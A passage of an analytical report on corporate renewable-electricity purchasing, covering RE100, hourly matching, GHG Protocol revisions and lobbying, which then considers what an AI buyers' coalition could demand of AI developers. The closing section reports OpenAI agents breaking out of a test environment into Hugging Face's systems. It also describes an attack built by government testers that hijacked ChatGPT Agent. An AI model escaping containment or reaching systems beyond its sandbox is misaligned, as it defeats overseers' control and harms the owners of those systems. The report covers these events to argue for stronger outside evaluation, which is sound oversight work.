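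In 2025, Microsoft also stopped buying unbundled certificates from existing plants. Its market-based scope 2 emissions rose from 2% or 3% of its total emissions in 2024 to 13%. Its total rose by about 26%, and scope 2 accounted for roughly half of that increase. The rest came mainly from its supply chain, which includes the steel and cement in new data centres.

Microsoft's scope 2 increase is partly an accounting effect, since giving up certificates that weren't adding generation would not have raised actual emissions. The market-based method therefore gave the company a reason to keep buying them. But Microsoft's demand for power is also growing, and readers can learn very little from an annual match of 100% about which plants ran to meet that demand.

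### What the grid models found

Three groups of modellers have compared these approaches in detail. Xu, Ricks and colleagues, in *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, studied companies in California and the Mountain West. Every rule in their model required companies to buy from new plants in their own region.

In the model, annual matching had almost no long-run effect on the grid's carbon emissions because other developers built less solar and wind power. Emissions matching did no better. Hourly matching cut emissions significantly because companies had to pay for clean power in hours when the market would otherwise have used gas. It also led them to buy long-duration storage and plants that can run at any time, which nobody would have built otherwise. The extra cost could exceed $20 per MWh. At $20, the illustrative data centre would pay about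 $17.5 million more a year.

Xu and colleagues' result for annual matching depends on government policy. When they added a strict clean-electricity standard for the whole grid, annual matching became the cheapest way to cut emissions further, although the total cut was modest. Such a standard presumably works like a state quota, where if a company keeps its certificates, utilities must use other plants to meet the quota.

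*On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* (Riepin and Brown, 2024) modelled the European grid with 10% of commercial and industrial demand in one country following each rule. It also required new, local plants, but found that annual matching did cut emissions. In Germany in 2025, annual matching cut them by 11.1 million tonnes out of 118.8 million, almost 80% of the largest cut from hourly matching (14 million tonnes).

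The gap was wider in Ireland in 2030, where hourly matching cut emissions by up to 0.4 million tonnes and annual matching by 0.2 million. Riepin and Brown found that hourly matching's relative advantage generally grew as grids became cleaner. On a grid that already has plenty of solar power, another solar farm does little to cut emissions in the hours when gas plants are still running.

In their Irish example for 2025, the cost of hourly matching depended mainly on how close companies came to 100%, and on what they could buy:

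| Share of use matched hourly | Technology available | Cost compared with annual matching |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | Wind, solar and batteries | Slightly higher |
| 98% | Wind, solar and batteries | 54% higher |
| 100% | Wind, solar and batteries | More than double |
| 100% | The same, plus long-duration storage | 42% higher |
| 100% | All of these, plus advanced plants that can run at any time | 15% higher |

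Companies with a constant demand of 220 MW that used only wind, solar and batteries needed 1.3 GW of wind and solar to match their demand annually, and up to 4 GW to match it in every hour. A rule requiring 100% hourly matching would make companies spend heavily to cover a few windless winter nights, when the same money could cut far more emissions elsewhere. A 90% or 95% target avoids most of that cost. Long-duration storage and advanced plants could make the last few hours cheaper to match, but Riepin and Brown had to estimate the costs of the advanced plants because companies have little experience building them.

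The consulting firm Tabors Caramanis Rudkevich (TCR) reached the opposite conclusion about emissions matching. It studied shops and data centres in five American areas and used the emissions rate at each point on the grid to calculate how much carbon dioxide a purchase avoids. Utility Dive reported that a retail company in PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid, would pay $113 per MWh for hourly matching and $6.30 for emissions matching. TCR found that emissions matching was the only annual approach that made companies carbon neutral in every area, while hourly matching required them to buy more than twice the electricity they needed.

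TCR and the Princeton group disagree mainly about what would have happened without the purchase. TCR's emissions rates show which plants reduce their output when a wind farm generates more. Xu and colleagues object that such rates assume a fixed set of plants. If another buyer would have paid for the same wind farm, the company's purchase avoided no emissions, however much coal power the farm replaces. In Princeton Engineering's *Buyer beware*, co-author Jesse Jenkins says the rates miss how a purchase changes "investment and retirement decisions across the system".

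This is a strong objection to claiming an exact number of tonnes, but the Princeton model is open to O'Shaughnessy's criticism that such models overestimate how many plants would be built without voluntary buyers. If wind farms in coal regions are short of buyers, emissions matching could do more good than Xu and colleagues found.

Much of the disagreement about annual matching probably also comes from how the studies treat other developers. Riepin and Brown assume national climate plans as the background and treat companies' plants as additional to the rest of the system, which is closer to the case where Xu and colleagues found an effect. Riepin and Brown also measure emissions reductions within each country's own power sector, so the EU's emissions cap could offset part of them.

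A study by the energy consultancy E3 suggests that scarcity matters more than whether companies match their electricity use hourly or annually. Both methods added generation when companies wanted more clean power than the market would supply by itself, but neither did when cheap renewables already exceeded that demand. This fits the evidence on unbundled certificates, where a surplus keeps prices low. It also weakens the case for hourly matching alone, because a region with plenty of clean power at all hours would have a surplus of hourly certificates too.

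### The fight over scope 2

In October 2025, GHG Protocol proposed two major changes to its market-based method. Large companies would have to match their certificates and contracts to their electricity use hour by hour, and the power would have to come from plants that could plausibly deliver it to them. Smaller companies could keep annual matching. Existing long-term contracts would stay valid, and companies without hourly data could use standard estimates of when they used power, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

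The proposal didn't require new plants. Xu's and Riepin's models did, so their results don't show what the proposal would have achieved. Under the proposal, the owner of the illustrative data centre could buy its night-time certificates from an old dam on the same grid. The dam would have run anyway, and its previous customers would have to take other power. RE100's rules do limit the age of plants, but they allow annual matching.

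These details matter because the market-based method has spread well beyond voluntary reporting. Global accounting standards, EU rules and California's disclosure law all draw on GHG Protocol, according to a release reproduced by the McGuinness Institute (2026). On 9 November 2026, a US appeals court let California's requirement to report scope 2 emissions take effect, a day before the first reports were due. The Governance & Accountability Institute's *What Still Counts* (2026) reports that the court noted about 82% of S&P 500 companies already use GHG Protocol's methods for these figures.

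Nearly 1,100 responses came in by the end of January 2026, and most were unenthusiastic about hourly matching. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reported that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured it. The most common objections were that it would discourage companies from buying clean power, that it would be hard to administer and audit, and that it should be optional. Non-profit groups and academics were split. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses, so the results mainly reflect the views of those who would have to follow the rules.

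Respondents also disagreed about how corporate purchases are supposed to help. The minutes of GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026) record two positions that staff summarised for the board in July 2026. Under "Three Pillars", companies would buy power that matches their use by hour and location and comes from incremental supply, so that they fund new plants where they need them. Under "Market Expansion", annual matching and wide boundaries would keep purchases cheap and simple, so that more companies put money into renewable energy.

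The evidence for Market Expansion is weaker. It works only if a larger certificate market leads to more building, and Europe's demand for certificates grew in 2025 while the price stayed close to zero. But its supporters are right that a strict rule could reduce total purchases. If hourly matching led half of the companies to stop buying, the others would have to achieve twice as much per megawatt-hour to keep the total effect the same.

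In an informal poll, a supermajority of the board favoured developing both approaches as separate measures with different permitted claims. The board hasn't decided whether companies must report both. If the data centre's solar farm were new and local, the company might report 42% on one measure and 100% on the other. If both measures were optional, the company would have an incentive to publish only the 100% figure.

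GHG Protocol is considering emissions matching separately, through a statement of the emissions that a company's actions avoid, reported alongside its ordinary emissions total. Leggett and Gillenwater (2025) argue for such a statement in *Limitations of Hourly Matching Claims for Scope 2 Reporting*. They say that companies want to claim they prevented emissions, so they should estimate that directly instead of matching megawatt-hours. This would at least address the right question, but a company would still have to estimate what would have happened without its purchase, and it would usually benefit from assuming that the plant needed its money.

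The 2015 rules remain in force at the end of 2026. GHG Protocol has merged the revision into a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GHG Protocol (2026) schedules another public consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. Until then, GHG Protocol advises companies that want to report the effects of their actions to list those effects separately from their emissions and not subtract them from the emissions total.

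Some change may come sooner through SBTi's rules for companies' emission targets. According to Trellis, SBTi has made hourly matching optional for now. But major energy users will have to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, Wright (2026) reported in November in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. The data centre could still claim 100% on an annual basis, but readers would also see its 42% hourly match.

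### Who writes the rules, and who gains

The companies that fund research on these rules tend to favour the rules that the research supports. Google, which set a goal of hourly matching in 2020, helped fund the Princeton study and gave a grant for Riepin and Brown's work. Meta funded TCR's study and belongs to the Emissions First Partnership, which promotes emissions matching and also includes Amazon, General Motors and Intel. This funding doesn't make the results wrong, and the Princeton team published its code and data. But companies can choose to fund researchers whose methods suit them, so the assumptions in studies that agree with their sponsors deserve extra scrutiny.

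Google would gain from rules that rewarded spending it has already planned. It has bought hourly certificates in every monthly auction of a mid-Atlantic market that opened in October 2025, according to Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*. Google also supported a fund to help five large registry operators handle such certificates. Only one was ready by November 2026, and the other four expect to finish in early 2027, which partly supports companies' complaints that the systems aren't ready.

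Meta would find hourly matching harder. Amanda Yang, its head of clean energy, said that rapid data-centre growth had led the company to match its total yearly use worldwide instead of pursuing a 24/7 strategy (S&P Global, *ET Highlights*, 2026). Meta still prefers to buy on the same grid as its data centres where it can. Emissions matching would let it build data centres wherever it can get power and buy clean electricity wherever that is cheapest.

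Data companies also have a financial interest in the rules. In the consultation, they supported hourly matching more than the companies that would pay for their services did. In Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Hourly Matching Webinar Q&A* (2025), a participant complained that corporate buyers held only about 16% of the seats on GHG Protocol's working group while data providers were well represented, a claim that nobody appears to have verified. On the other side, *Impact Accounting and Hourly Matching*, from WattTime, which supplies the emissions data that impact accounting needs, claims that buying renewables globally could cut emissions by 370% more than local hourly matching. Owners of old dams and wind farms would gain most from keeping the current rules, because annual matching and wide boundaries give them the most customers.

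In October 2026, a group of civil-society organisations called for balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest in corporate standards. WRI (2026), the research institute that co-founded GHG Protocol, welcomed these principles. Balance is hard because the people who understand electricity accounting best mostly work for companies that buy, sell or track power. RE100's record is somewhat encouraging. It depends on its members for fees and publicity, yet it adopted the certificate requirement when most of those who took a side opposed it.

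### The 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition

Climate Group has started a separate coalition for hourly matching, the 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition, instead of making it a condition of RE100 membership. RE100 members can report hourly matching and get extra credit for it in the progress table. The coalition published its first technical criteria in June 2025, as Argus' *Climate Group publishes guidance on granular EACs* (2025) reported, and launched publicly on 23 June 2026 with corporate members including Google, AstraZeneca and Unilever.

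The 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition's criteria cover more of what the models require than RE100's do. Companies must match certificates to their use by time and place, and Climate Group also applies a 15-year age limit, with exemptions. The coalition also accepts carbon-free electricity that isn't renewable, which gives companies more options at night. However, its members have committed only to measure and report their hourly matching in at least one market, according to BusinessGreen's *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (2026). A company could meet that commitment by reporting that its solar farm covers 42% of its data centre's use, without buying any clean power for the night.

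## Has RE100 changed government policy or suppliers' conduct?

RE100 spends much of its effort lobbying governments, because accounting rules can't help a company that has no renewable power to buy. In South Korea, RE100 members get only 12% of their electricity from renewable sources, compared with 53% worldwide, according to Climate Group's *Our work in South Korea*. Successful lobbying could matter more than anything the members buy, because a better electricity law helps every company in a country. RE100 probably influenced one narrow reform in China, but elections, trade and energy security explain more of what has happened in South Korea.

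### How the lobbying works

Members report each year where they struggle to buy renewable power, and why. RE100's staff and local partners use these reports to write recommendations for each priority country, then recruit members to sign letters and meet officials. In Japan, for example, more than 60 members signed a statement to the government in June 2024, and five met ministry officials that October, according to Climate Group's *Our work in Japan*.

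The members' combined demand gives officials a reason to take these meetings. In South Korea, members use over 60 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, about 10% of the national total, according to Global Renewables Alliance's *Private-sector urges Korea to lead APAC renewable energy race* (2025). Only 12% of that is renewable, so they still need about 53 TWh. Generating that much from solar would take 40 gigawatts (GW) of panels, on the rough assumption that they run at 15% of capacity. South Korea's total renewable capacity is less than 40 GW.

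However, RE100 can't threaten a government with much. It is lenient with members that miss a target because renewable power isn't available, so they can keep their factories in South Korea and stay in the coalition whatever the government does.

In its latest impact report, RE100 says it "positively influenced" more than five policies, targets and tariffs in 2025. This is hard to prove, since the governments might have acted anyway. The claim is more credible where RE100 asked for the change before it was made, officials cited its request as a reason, and nothing else explains the change equally well.

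### China's green certificates

China started issuing green electricity certificates (GECs) in 2017, and RE100 objected to two features of the system. A wind farm could sell a GEC to a factory and a carbon credit for the same electricity to someone else, so both buyers would claim the same benefit. The certificates also had no expiry date, so a company could use one from 2018 to cover its electricity in 2024.

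RE100 says it began talks in 2017 with the China Renewable Energy Engineering Institute, which works on the certificate system. It published an assessment of China's green electricity certificates in 2020 and from then on accepted them only conditionally, according to 人民网 (2025), the website of the People's Daily. Companies had to supply extra proof that a project would not also claim carbon credits. Many Chinese companies bought certificates from the international I-REC system instead, according to China Policy's *RE100 recognises the PRC's green electricity certificates*. According to 康 (2025), *我国绿证获认可，交易持续升温*, some multinationals insisted that their suppliers buy Western certificates, and this cost Chinese renewable-energy companies hundreds of millions of yuan a year.

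The Chinese government then fixed both faults. In July 2023, three agencies issued a notice that replaced the original pilot scheme and extended GECs to all renewable projects, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *An insight in China's green energy certificate regime and its latest developments*. Later rules made each certificate valid for two years and stopped projects from claiming both a GEC and a carbon credit for the same power. RE100 dropped its conditions on 24 March 2025 and announced the change in May.

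China's fixes to its certificates are the best evidence of RE100's influence. RE100 described the faults years before China fixed them, the fixes matched its objections, and the delay was hurting Chinese companies. RE100 also had leverage, because its members couldn't freely count the certificates until it approved them. S&P Global (2024) reported that in June 2024 Zhang, a supporter of China's carbon-credit scheme, cited RE100's demand for extra proof when he urged the National Energy Administration to prevent double claims. But he also wanted the UN's aviation agency to accept Chinese carbon credits so that airlines could use them, which gave China a reason to act apart from RE100's demand.

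China's reasons for the wider reform were mostly domestic. In explaining that year's certificate policy, the National Energy Administration, 国家能源局 (2025), said that mismatched supply and demand kept pushing prices down, leaving green power badly undervalued. The policy, 国家发展改革委's *关于促进可再生能源绿色电力证书市场高质量发展的意见* (2025), aims to combine compulsory and voluntary green purchases by 2027, with international use as one goal among several. Officials also use the certificates to assess provinces' renewable targets and aluminium producers' use of green power, according to People's Daily's *China's green system wins key approval* (2025).

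Trade was another motive. China Daily reports that Chinese officials have been seeking an agreement with the European Union to recognise each other's certificates, which could help exporters under carbon-related trade rules. RE100 is also not the only group credited with influencing policy. In the European Chamber's *Renewable Energy*, the chair of the business group's energy committee says it played a "pivotal role" in China's green-power reforms.

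China would almost certainly have built a national certificate system without RE100. But RE100 probably shaped the certificates' expiry date and the ban on double claims, and may have led China to adopt both rules sooner.

The reform's effect on generation is much more doubtful. Climate Group told companies in *China’s energy market ‘open for business’ after support from RE100 on certificates* (2025) that their purchases would now have "verifiable, real-world impact". The new rules verify only who owns a megawatt-hour and when a plant generated it. An Oxford Institute for Energy Studies paper, *Green certificates with Chinese characteristics* (2023), listed double counting and lack of additionality as separate problems, and the changes RE100 asked for addressed only double counting. According to Dialogue Earth, China's guidance on accounting for non-fossil electricity contains no specific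 rule on proving additionality.

RE100's members are also too small a part of the market to create a shortage. They reported using 77 TWh of renewable electricity in China, equivalent to 77 million certificates. China issued 1.9 billion tradable certificates in 2025 (Zheng 2026, *China issues record number of green electricity certificates*). Even if recognition led members to double their purchases, they would use about another 4% of that supply.

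### South Korea before and after an election

RE100 claims more influence in South Korea, but the evidence is weaker. It says it had long pressed the government to stop "double charging" in power purchase agreements, and the government acted on this in January 2023. It also says that a national climate plan published that March directly copied wording from its policy messages. If so, officials had at least read those messages, but a sentence in a plan commits a government to very little.

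RE100's influence seems most plausible on PPA rules, because its requests were specific and came from companies that wanted to sign contracts. In 2025 a new government removed the minimum size for on-site PPAs, as RE100 had recommended, and began piloting a brokerage market. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, predicted further changes that would let small plants and small customers sign PPAs, and said these changes would help companies carry out RE100 pledges. None of this shows how many plants developers have built because of the new rules.

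In October 2023, the previous government, under President Yoon Suk Yeol, launched a rival to RE100 called the Carbon Free Alliance, which counted nuclear power and hydrogen as well as renewables. RE100 evidently mattered enough for the government to want an alternative, but it had not persuaded the government to rely on renewables.

Policy changed much more after Lee Jae-myung won the presidency in June 2025. RE100 emphasizes his inaugural speech, in which he promised to improve companies' competitiveness "through RE100". A month earlier, RE100's head had called on Korean television for at least 33% renewable electricity by 2030. But industrial parks that run entirely on renewable power, called RE100 parks, were already central to Lee's election promises, according to MLex's *South Korea moving fast to build industrial sites addressing AI, clean-energy issues* (2025). RE100 had also made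 similar arguments to Yoon's government, so the election explains the change better than the lobbying does.

RE100 may have influenced Lee's party before the campaign. Climate Group says Korean parliamentary records mention RE100 more than once a week. But it also says "RE100" has become a byword for renewable electricity in South Korea, so some of those mentions may not refer to the organisation or its pledge.

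Lee's government set a target of 100 GW of renewable capacity by 2030. In its impact report, RE100 says its "corporate demand and policy work" translated into this target. However, an earlier national plan had already aimed for 121.9 GW by 2038, according to PV Tech's *South Korea to almost triple renewable energy capacity to 100GW by 2030*, so the new target mainly speeds up planned growth. The government also expects renewables to supply 20% of electricity in 2030, below the 33% RE100 asked for.

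Officials have given other reasons for the target. Modern Power Systems' *South Korea sets 20% renewable power goal for 2030* reports that climate minister Kim Sung-hwan said the transition would protect the country from shocks such as the conflict in the Middle East. A Korean presentation to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, linked the policy to Europe's carbon border tariff and other countries' export controls. When Lee presented his green industrial strategy in October 2026, he stressed competitiveness and protection from the climate crisis, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to accelerate renewable energy expansion to 100GW by 2030* (2026). Competitiveness could include keeping customers that want goods made with renewable power, so RE100's members may have had some influence, but the official statements don't show how much.

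So far the government has announced far more than developers have built:

| | Announced | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable capacity | 100 GW by 2030 | Under 40 GW in October 2026 |
| Renewable share of generation | 20% by 2030 | 11.4% in 2025 |
| RE100 industrial parks | Special law by the end of 2025 | Not yet law in August 2026 |

Kim expects developers to add at least 10 GW of solar a year from 2027, according to *출범 1년 기후부, 재생에너지 가속 페달* (이, 2026). At 10 GW a year, capacity would reach about 80 GW at the end of 2030, and the other 20 GW would have to come from wind or faster solar construction. In September 2026, the climate ministry announced plans to redesign the grid for more than 100 GW of renewable energy, according to *South Korea plans to accommodate over 100 GW of renewable energy* (Enerdata, 2026).

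A change that doesn't depend on corporate buyers may matter more for new plants. In May 2026 a parliamentary committee approved a bill to replace the quota system for power companies with government auctions for long-term, fixed-price contracts, as 경향신문's *기후부 “에너지 전환 목표 이행 제도적 기반 마련”* reported. Such contracts would give lenders the same security as a PPA with a company. If they pay for most of the new capacity, little of that capacity can be credited to RE100's members or its PPA reforms.

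The industrial parks carry RE100's name but also serve other goals. Lee ordered cheaper electricity for them in July 2025 and wanted them to use surplus power from the southwest, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jae Myung Orders "Devise Bold Electricity Discount Measures for RE100 Industrial Complexes"*. That October, a member of his party introduced a bill. The newspaper Asia Today reported that by July 2026 the bill was still in a subcommittee, officials hadn't chosen a pilot site, and companies were lukewarm because many already had their own plans for buying renewable power. In August the ruling party considered merging the bill with another after the opposition complained that the two would favour the southwest, according to the business daily Edaily (2026).

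### Taiwan, Thailand and Japan

RE100 also reports new green tariffs in Taiwan and Thailand, which let companies buy renewable power from a utility without negotiating a PPA. It says Taiwan's tariff matches its recommendations, but this doesn't show that RE100 caused the match. RE100 launched its Thai campaign only in 2025, the year the tariff came in, so its lobbying had little time to affect the design, although members may have asked for something similar earlier. The first Thai tariff uses certificates from state-run plants. A second, planned for 2026, offers power from new plants and is more likely to add renewable generation.

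In 2024, RE100 asked Japan's government to triple renewable capacity from 121 GW to 363 GW by 2035, KFGO reported. For 2025, RE100's impact report claims only that senior officials were willing to explore changes to the certificate system. Japanese companies also lobby through other groups. Eco-Business' *Japan now hosts second highest number of RE100 firms after United States* reports that 92 companies, including Sony, Nissan and Ricoh, asked through the Japan Climate Initiative for roughly twice the government's renewable target at the time. If the government grants such requests, it would be hard to say which coalition persuaded it.

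### Lobbying in the other direction

RE100 bars its members from lobbying for fossil fuels against renewables, but a member can sign RE100's letters and also pay fees to a trade association that argues for different policies. Many of RE100's Japanese members belong to Keidanren, the country's main business federation, which also represents steelmakers and power companies with very different interests. Ministers may therefore hear conflicting positions from RE100 and Keidanren, even though some of the same companies fund both.

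RE100's impact report covers only RE100's own lobbying, so its list of successes can't show the net effect of its members' political activity. InfluenceMap, a think tank that grades climate lobbying, collects the kind of evidence that could show this effect. It scores what an organisation asks for separately from how actively it lobbies, and it records links between companies and associations. InfluenceMap's *Renewable Energy Association for Sustainable Power Supply (REASP)* gives the association 82% for its positions but only 14% for the intensity of its lobbying. Averaging only the position scores would overstate how much such a group offsets a federation that lobbies constantly.

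A fair test would compare each RE100 member's score with the scores of its trade associations, giving more weight to the associations that lobby most. It would also have to cover the years before the member joined. Otherwise RE100 would appear to have changed the politics of a company that had always supported renewables.

### Conditions on suppliers

Some companies also require their suppliers to use renewable power, which is the closest precedent for buyers imposing a safety condition on an AI developer. RE100's pledge covers only a member's own electricity, so each member decides whether to set such a requirement. RE100 encouraged members to do so in a 2017 guide based on the experience of Apple, BT and IKEA.

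Apple began its supplier programme in 2015 and expects suppliers to use 100% renewable electricity for everything they make for Apple by 2030. The condition applies only to Apple's orders, so a supplier may be able to meet it without buying any more renewable power. Suppose a factory uses 100,000 MWh a year, including 20,000 MWh on parts for Apple, and already buys 25,000 MWh of renewable power. It can assign 20,000 MWh of that renewable power to Apple's parts and report them as 100% renewable. The renewable share for its other customers then drops from 25% to about 6%.

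TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker that supplies Apple, went further. In July 2020 it joined RE100 and signed a 20-year contract for the full output of a planned 920-megawatt offshore wind project. It committed to 100% renewable power company-wide by 2050, and later moved the date up to 2040. Apple was TSMC's largest customer at the time, so its condition may well have mattered, but it doesn't explain why the pledge also covered chips made for other customers. Some of those customers have climate goals, and a Taiwanese law that took effect in 2021 requires the largest electricity users to obtain some renewable capacity.

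Samsung Electronics, which sells Apple screens and memory chips, joined RE100 in 2022 with a 2050 target, 20 years after Apple's deadline. Apple's condition evidently didn't determine the whole company's timetable. Investors had also been pressing Samsung to set a climate goal. To separate these causes, researchers could compare the renewable power purchases of factories that supply Apple with those of similar factories that don't, before and after Apple set its condition.

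The clothing company H&M offers better evidence that a customer can change what suppliers buy. H&M applies RE100's rules across its supply chain and has helped more than 700 factories in China start using GECs, according to China Policy. SAIS Observer's *The Ugly Duckling of China's Emissions Control Regime* (2024) reports that most GEC purchases in China were then voluntary, and that some came from suppliers whose customers demanded green power. Without H&M, many of the 700 factories probably wouldn't have bought certificates. But China's certificate market was oversupplied, so their purchases are unlikely to have led to many new renewable power plants.

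Customers' demands on suppliers may also affect policy. IHS Markit noted that utilities' control of power supply in China, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam made it hard for companies to buy renewable power, even as the targets of customers such as Apple, Google and BMW put pressure on them to do so. A Korean manufacturer that might lose an export contract has a strong reason to ask its government for better rules, and ministers may take it more seriously than a foreign non-profit. This effect would fit Lee's emphasis on competitiveness, but the evidence for it is only circumstantial. It also depends on what customers demand, because a manufacturer that can satisfy them by buying cheap certificates has no need to ask the government for better rules.

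## What would an AI buyers' coalition have to demand to change developers' conduct?

Like a manufacturer buying cheap certificates, an AI developer will probably do no more than its customers require. Buyers who want to change how developers test and secure their models would have to demand something the developers aren't already doing. No coalition of private companies appears to be setting safety conditions for frontier AI developers, so the main guide to what one should ask for is the record of electricity buyers' coalitions. Any lessons from that record are inferences, because AI is a very different product from electricity.

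### The nearest efforts so far

Some large companies have joined AI safety groups, but these groups don't set terms of purchase. PayPal helped found the Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The coalition develops security guidance and tools, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024). NIST (2024), the US standards agency, listed Bank of America, Citigroup and BP as members of its AI safety consortium. Neither group appears to commit its members to refuse to buy a product that fails a test.

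In 2026 Anthropic gave a group of companies access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely. According to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026), the group, called Project Glasswing, includes Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase and uses the model to find and fix security flaws. Companies like these might form a buyer coalition, but here Anthropic, the seller, chose the members and set the conditions.

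Private buyers have pressured developers, mainly to protect themselves. In September 2026, Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears* relayed a report that several large technology companies might restrict their use of advanced models. They wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to guarantee not to misuse customers' intellectual property. Palantir wanted an irrevocable promise that Anthropic would keep none of its data. Customers had also objected when Anthropic began keeping usage logs for 30 days to guard against new kinds of attack. Their confidentiality concerns may be reasonable, but deleting the logs would make misuse harder to detect.

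A powerful customer can put a developer under pressure, but it won't necessarily press for more safety. The US Defense Department's $200 million contract with Anthropic, signed in July 2025, barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department tried to remove those limits, and when Anthropic refused, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*.

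### What buyers could ask for

The possible demands differ mainly in how much of a developer's conduct they could change:

| Demand | Example | Closest electricity purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for the buyer's own use | The developer keeps none of the buyer's data | None |
| Proof of an existing practice | A certificate for the developer's management system | Unbundled certificate from an old dam |
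| A change across the developer | Outside evaluation before each major release | PPA for a plant that needs the contract |
| New evaluation capacity | Five years of funding for a team that doesn't exist yet | PPA signed before construction |

A company has good reasons to protect its own data, but doing so has little effect on the risks a model poses to anyone else.

A developer can easily supply proof of a practice it already follows. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for managing AI systems, and an auditor can certify that a company meets it. The first customers to insist on a certificate might lead a developer to improve its procedures, but once certified, the developer can send the certificate to another thousand customers without doing anything else.

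Asking for a published safety policy would have the same weakness, because many developers could comply without changing their conduct. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (AI Business, 2024). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that developers' policies already include commitments to test for dangerous capabilities and to protect models from theft. A coalition that demanded such a policy could soon report that most of its suppliers complied, much as RE100 members can report 100% renewable electricity using certificates from plants built long ago.

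Outside testing can lead developers to change their products. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its researchers found two security flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Fixing such flaws protects every customer, including those who didn't ask for testing.

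If a coalition demands more testing, there must also be people to do it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, spending a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

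Buyers could help pay for more evaluators, and a long commitment would matter for much the same reason as in a PPA. Suppose 100 companies each pay $100,000 a year into a fund, and an experienced evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing. The fund could support 20 evaluators. But if the companies renew their payments one year at a time, the fund can't guarantee jobs beyond the next renewal, so it will struggle to attract good people or train new ones. A five-year commitment would solve much of that problem.

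But if 15 of the 20 would otherwise have worked for another evaluator, the fund has added only five. Similarly, where a shortage of grid connections limits construction, another PPA mainly changes which plants get built. Spending money on training would add more capacity than outbidding other evaluators for staff.

Buyers' money could also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said the problem was money and asked who would pay for evaluations. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant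 business with the developer.

A buyers' fund would avoid that conflict, but it would not give the evaluators access. OpenAI decided how many days the Hugging Face investigators could spend on site, so a coalition would need to negotiate access as well as pay for the work.

### A change that developers can't reassign

A renewable-energy certificate can move from one buyer to another without any change at the power plant, but a developer can't easily reassign a change to how it trains a model. If outside evaluators find that a model deceives its users and the developer retrains it, everyone who uses the new version benefits, including customers outside the coalition. This is the best reason to think that AI buyers could avoid the main weakness of the certificate market.

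It doesn't make the change additional. If the developer would have retrained the model anyway, the buyers' demand achieved nothing, however many people benefited.

Reassignment could also return if the developer sells different products to different customers. Suppose a developer offers an older model that outsiders have tested thoroughly and a newer one that they haven't, and half its customers use each. A coalition insists on independently evaluated AI, so the developer moves the members to the older model and offers the newer one to everyone else. The members can truthfully say they use only evaluated models, but the developer hasn't had any more testing done.

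Developers already divide their products in ways that would make this possible. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations and that OpenAI split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after US officials raised concerns about its capabilities. These restrictions sensibly limited access to dangerous capabilities, but a developer could use the same arrangements to sell an "assured" version to cautious customers, possibly at a higher price, while leaving its other work unchanged.

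A condition limited to the product a customer buys would also miss some of the most serious risks. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If a bank had required full testing of every model it used, that requirement would not have applied to the prototype. An effective condition would have to cover the developer's most capable models wherever the developer uses them, including internally.

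### One clause and four tests

A coalition might ask each developer to accept this illustrative clause:

> From 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030, an outside evaluator with no other business with the developer will examine the developer's most capable models before release and, at least once a year, those used only internally. The evaluator will have the same access as the developer's own risk team. It may interview staff privately and publish its findings without the developer's approval. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and the evaluator may dispute the redactions publicly. If the developer breaks this clause, the customer may end the contract without penalty and recover 20% of the past year's fees.

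Four questions help show whether the clause would add anything: Does the developer already do what it requires? Does the law already require it? Does the clause have a start and end date? Can the customer enforce it?

A clause that asked only for outside testing would not change OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company inviting outsiders to test its models well before the Hugging Face breach. The clause's terms on testers' access and the publication of results therefore matter far more than whether it calls the testing "independent".

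In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic later became more open in negotiations, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

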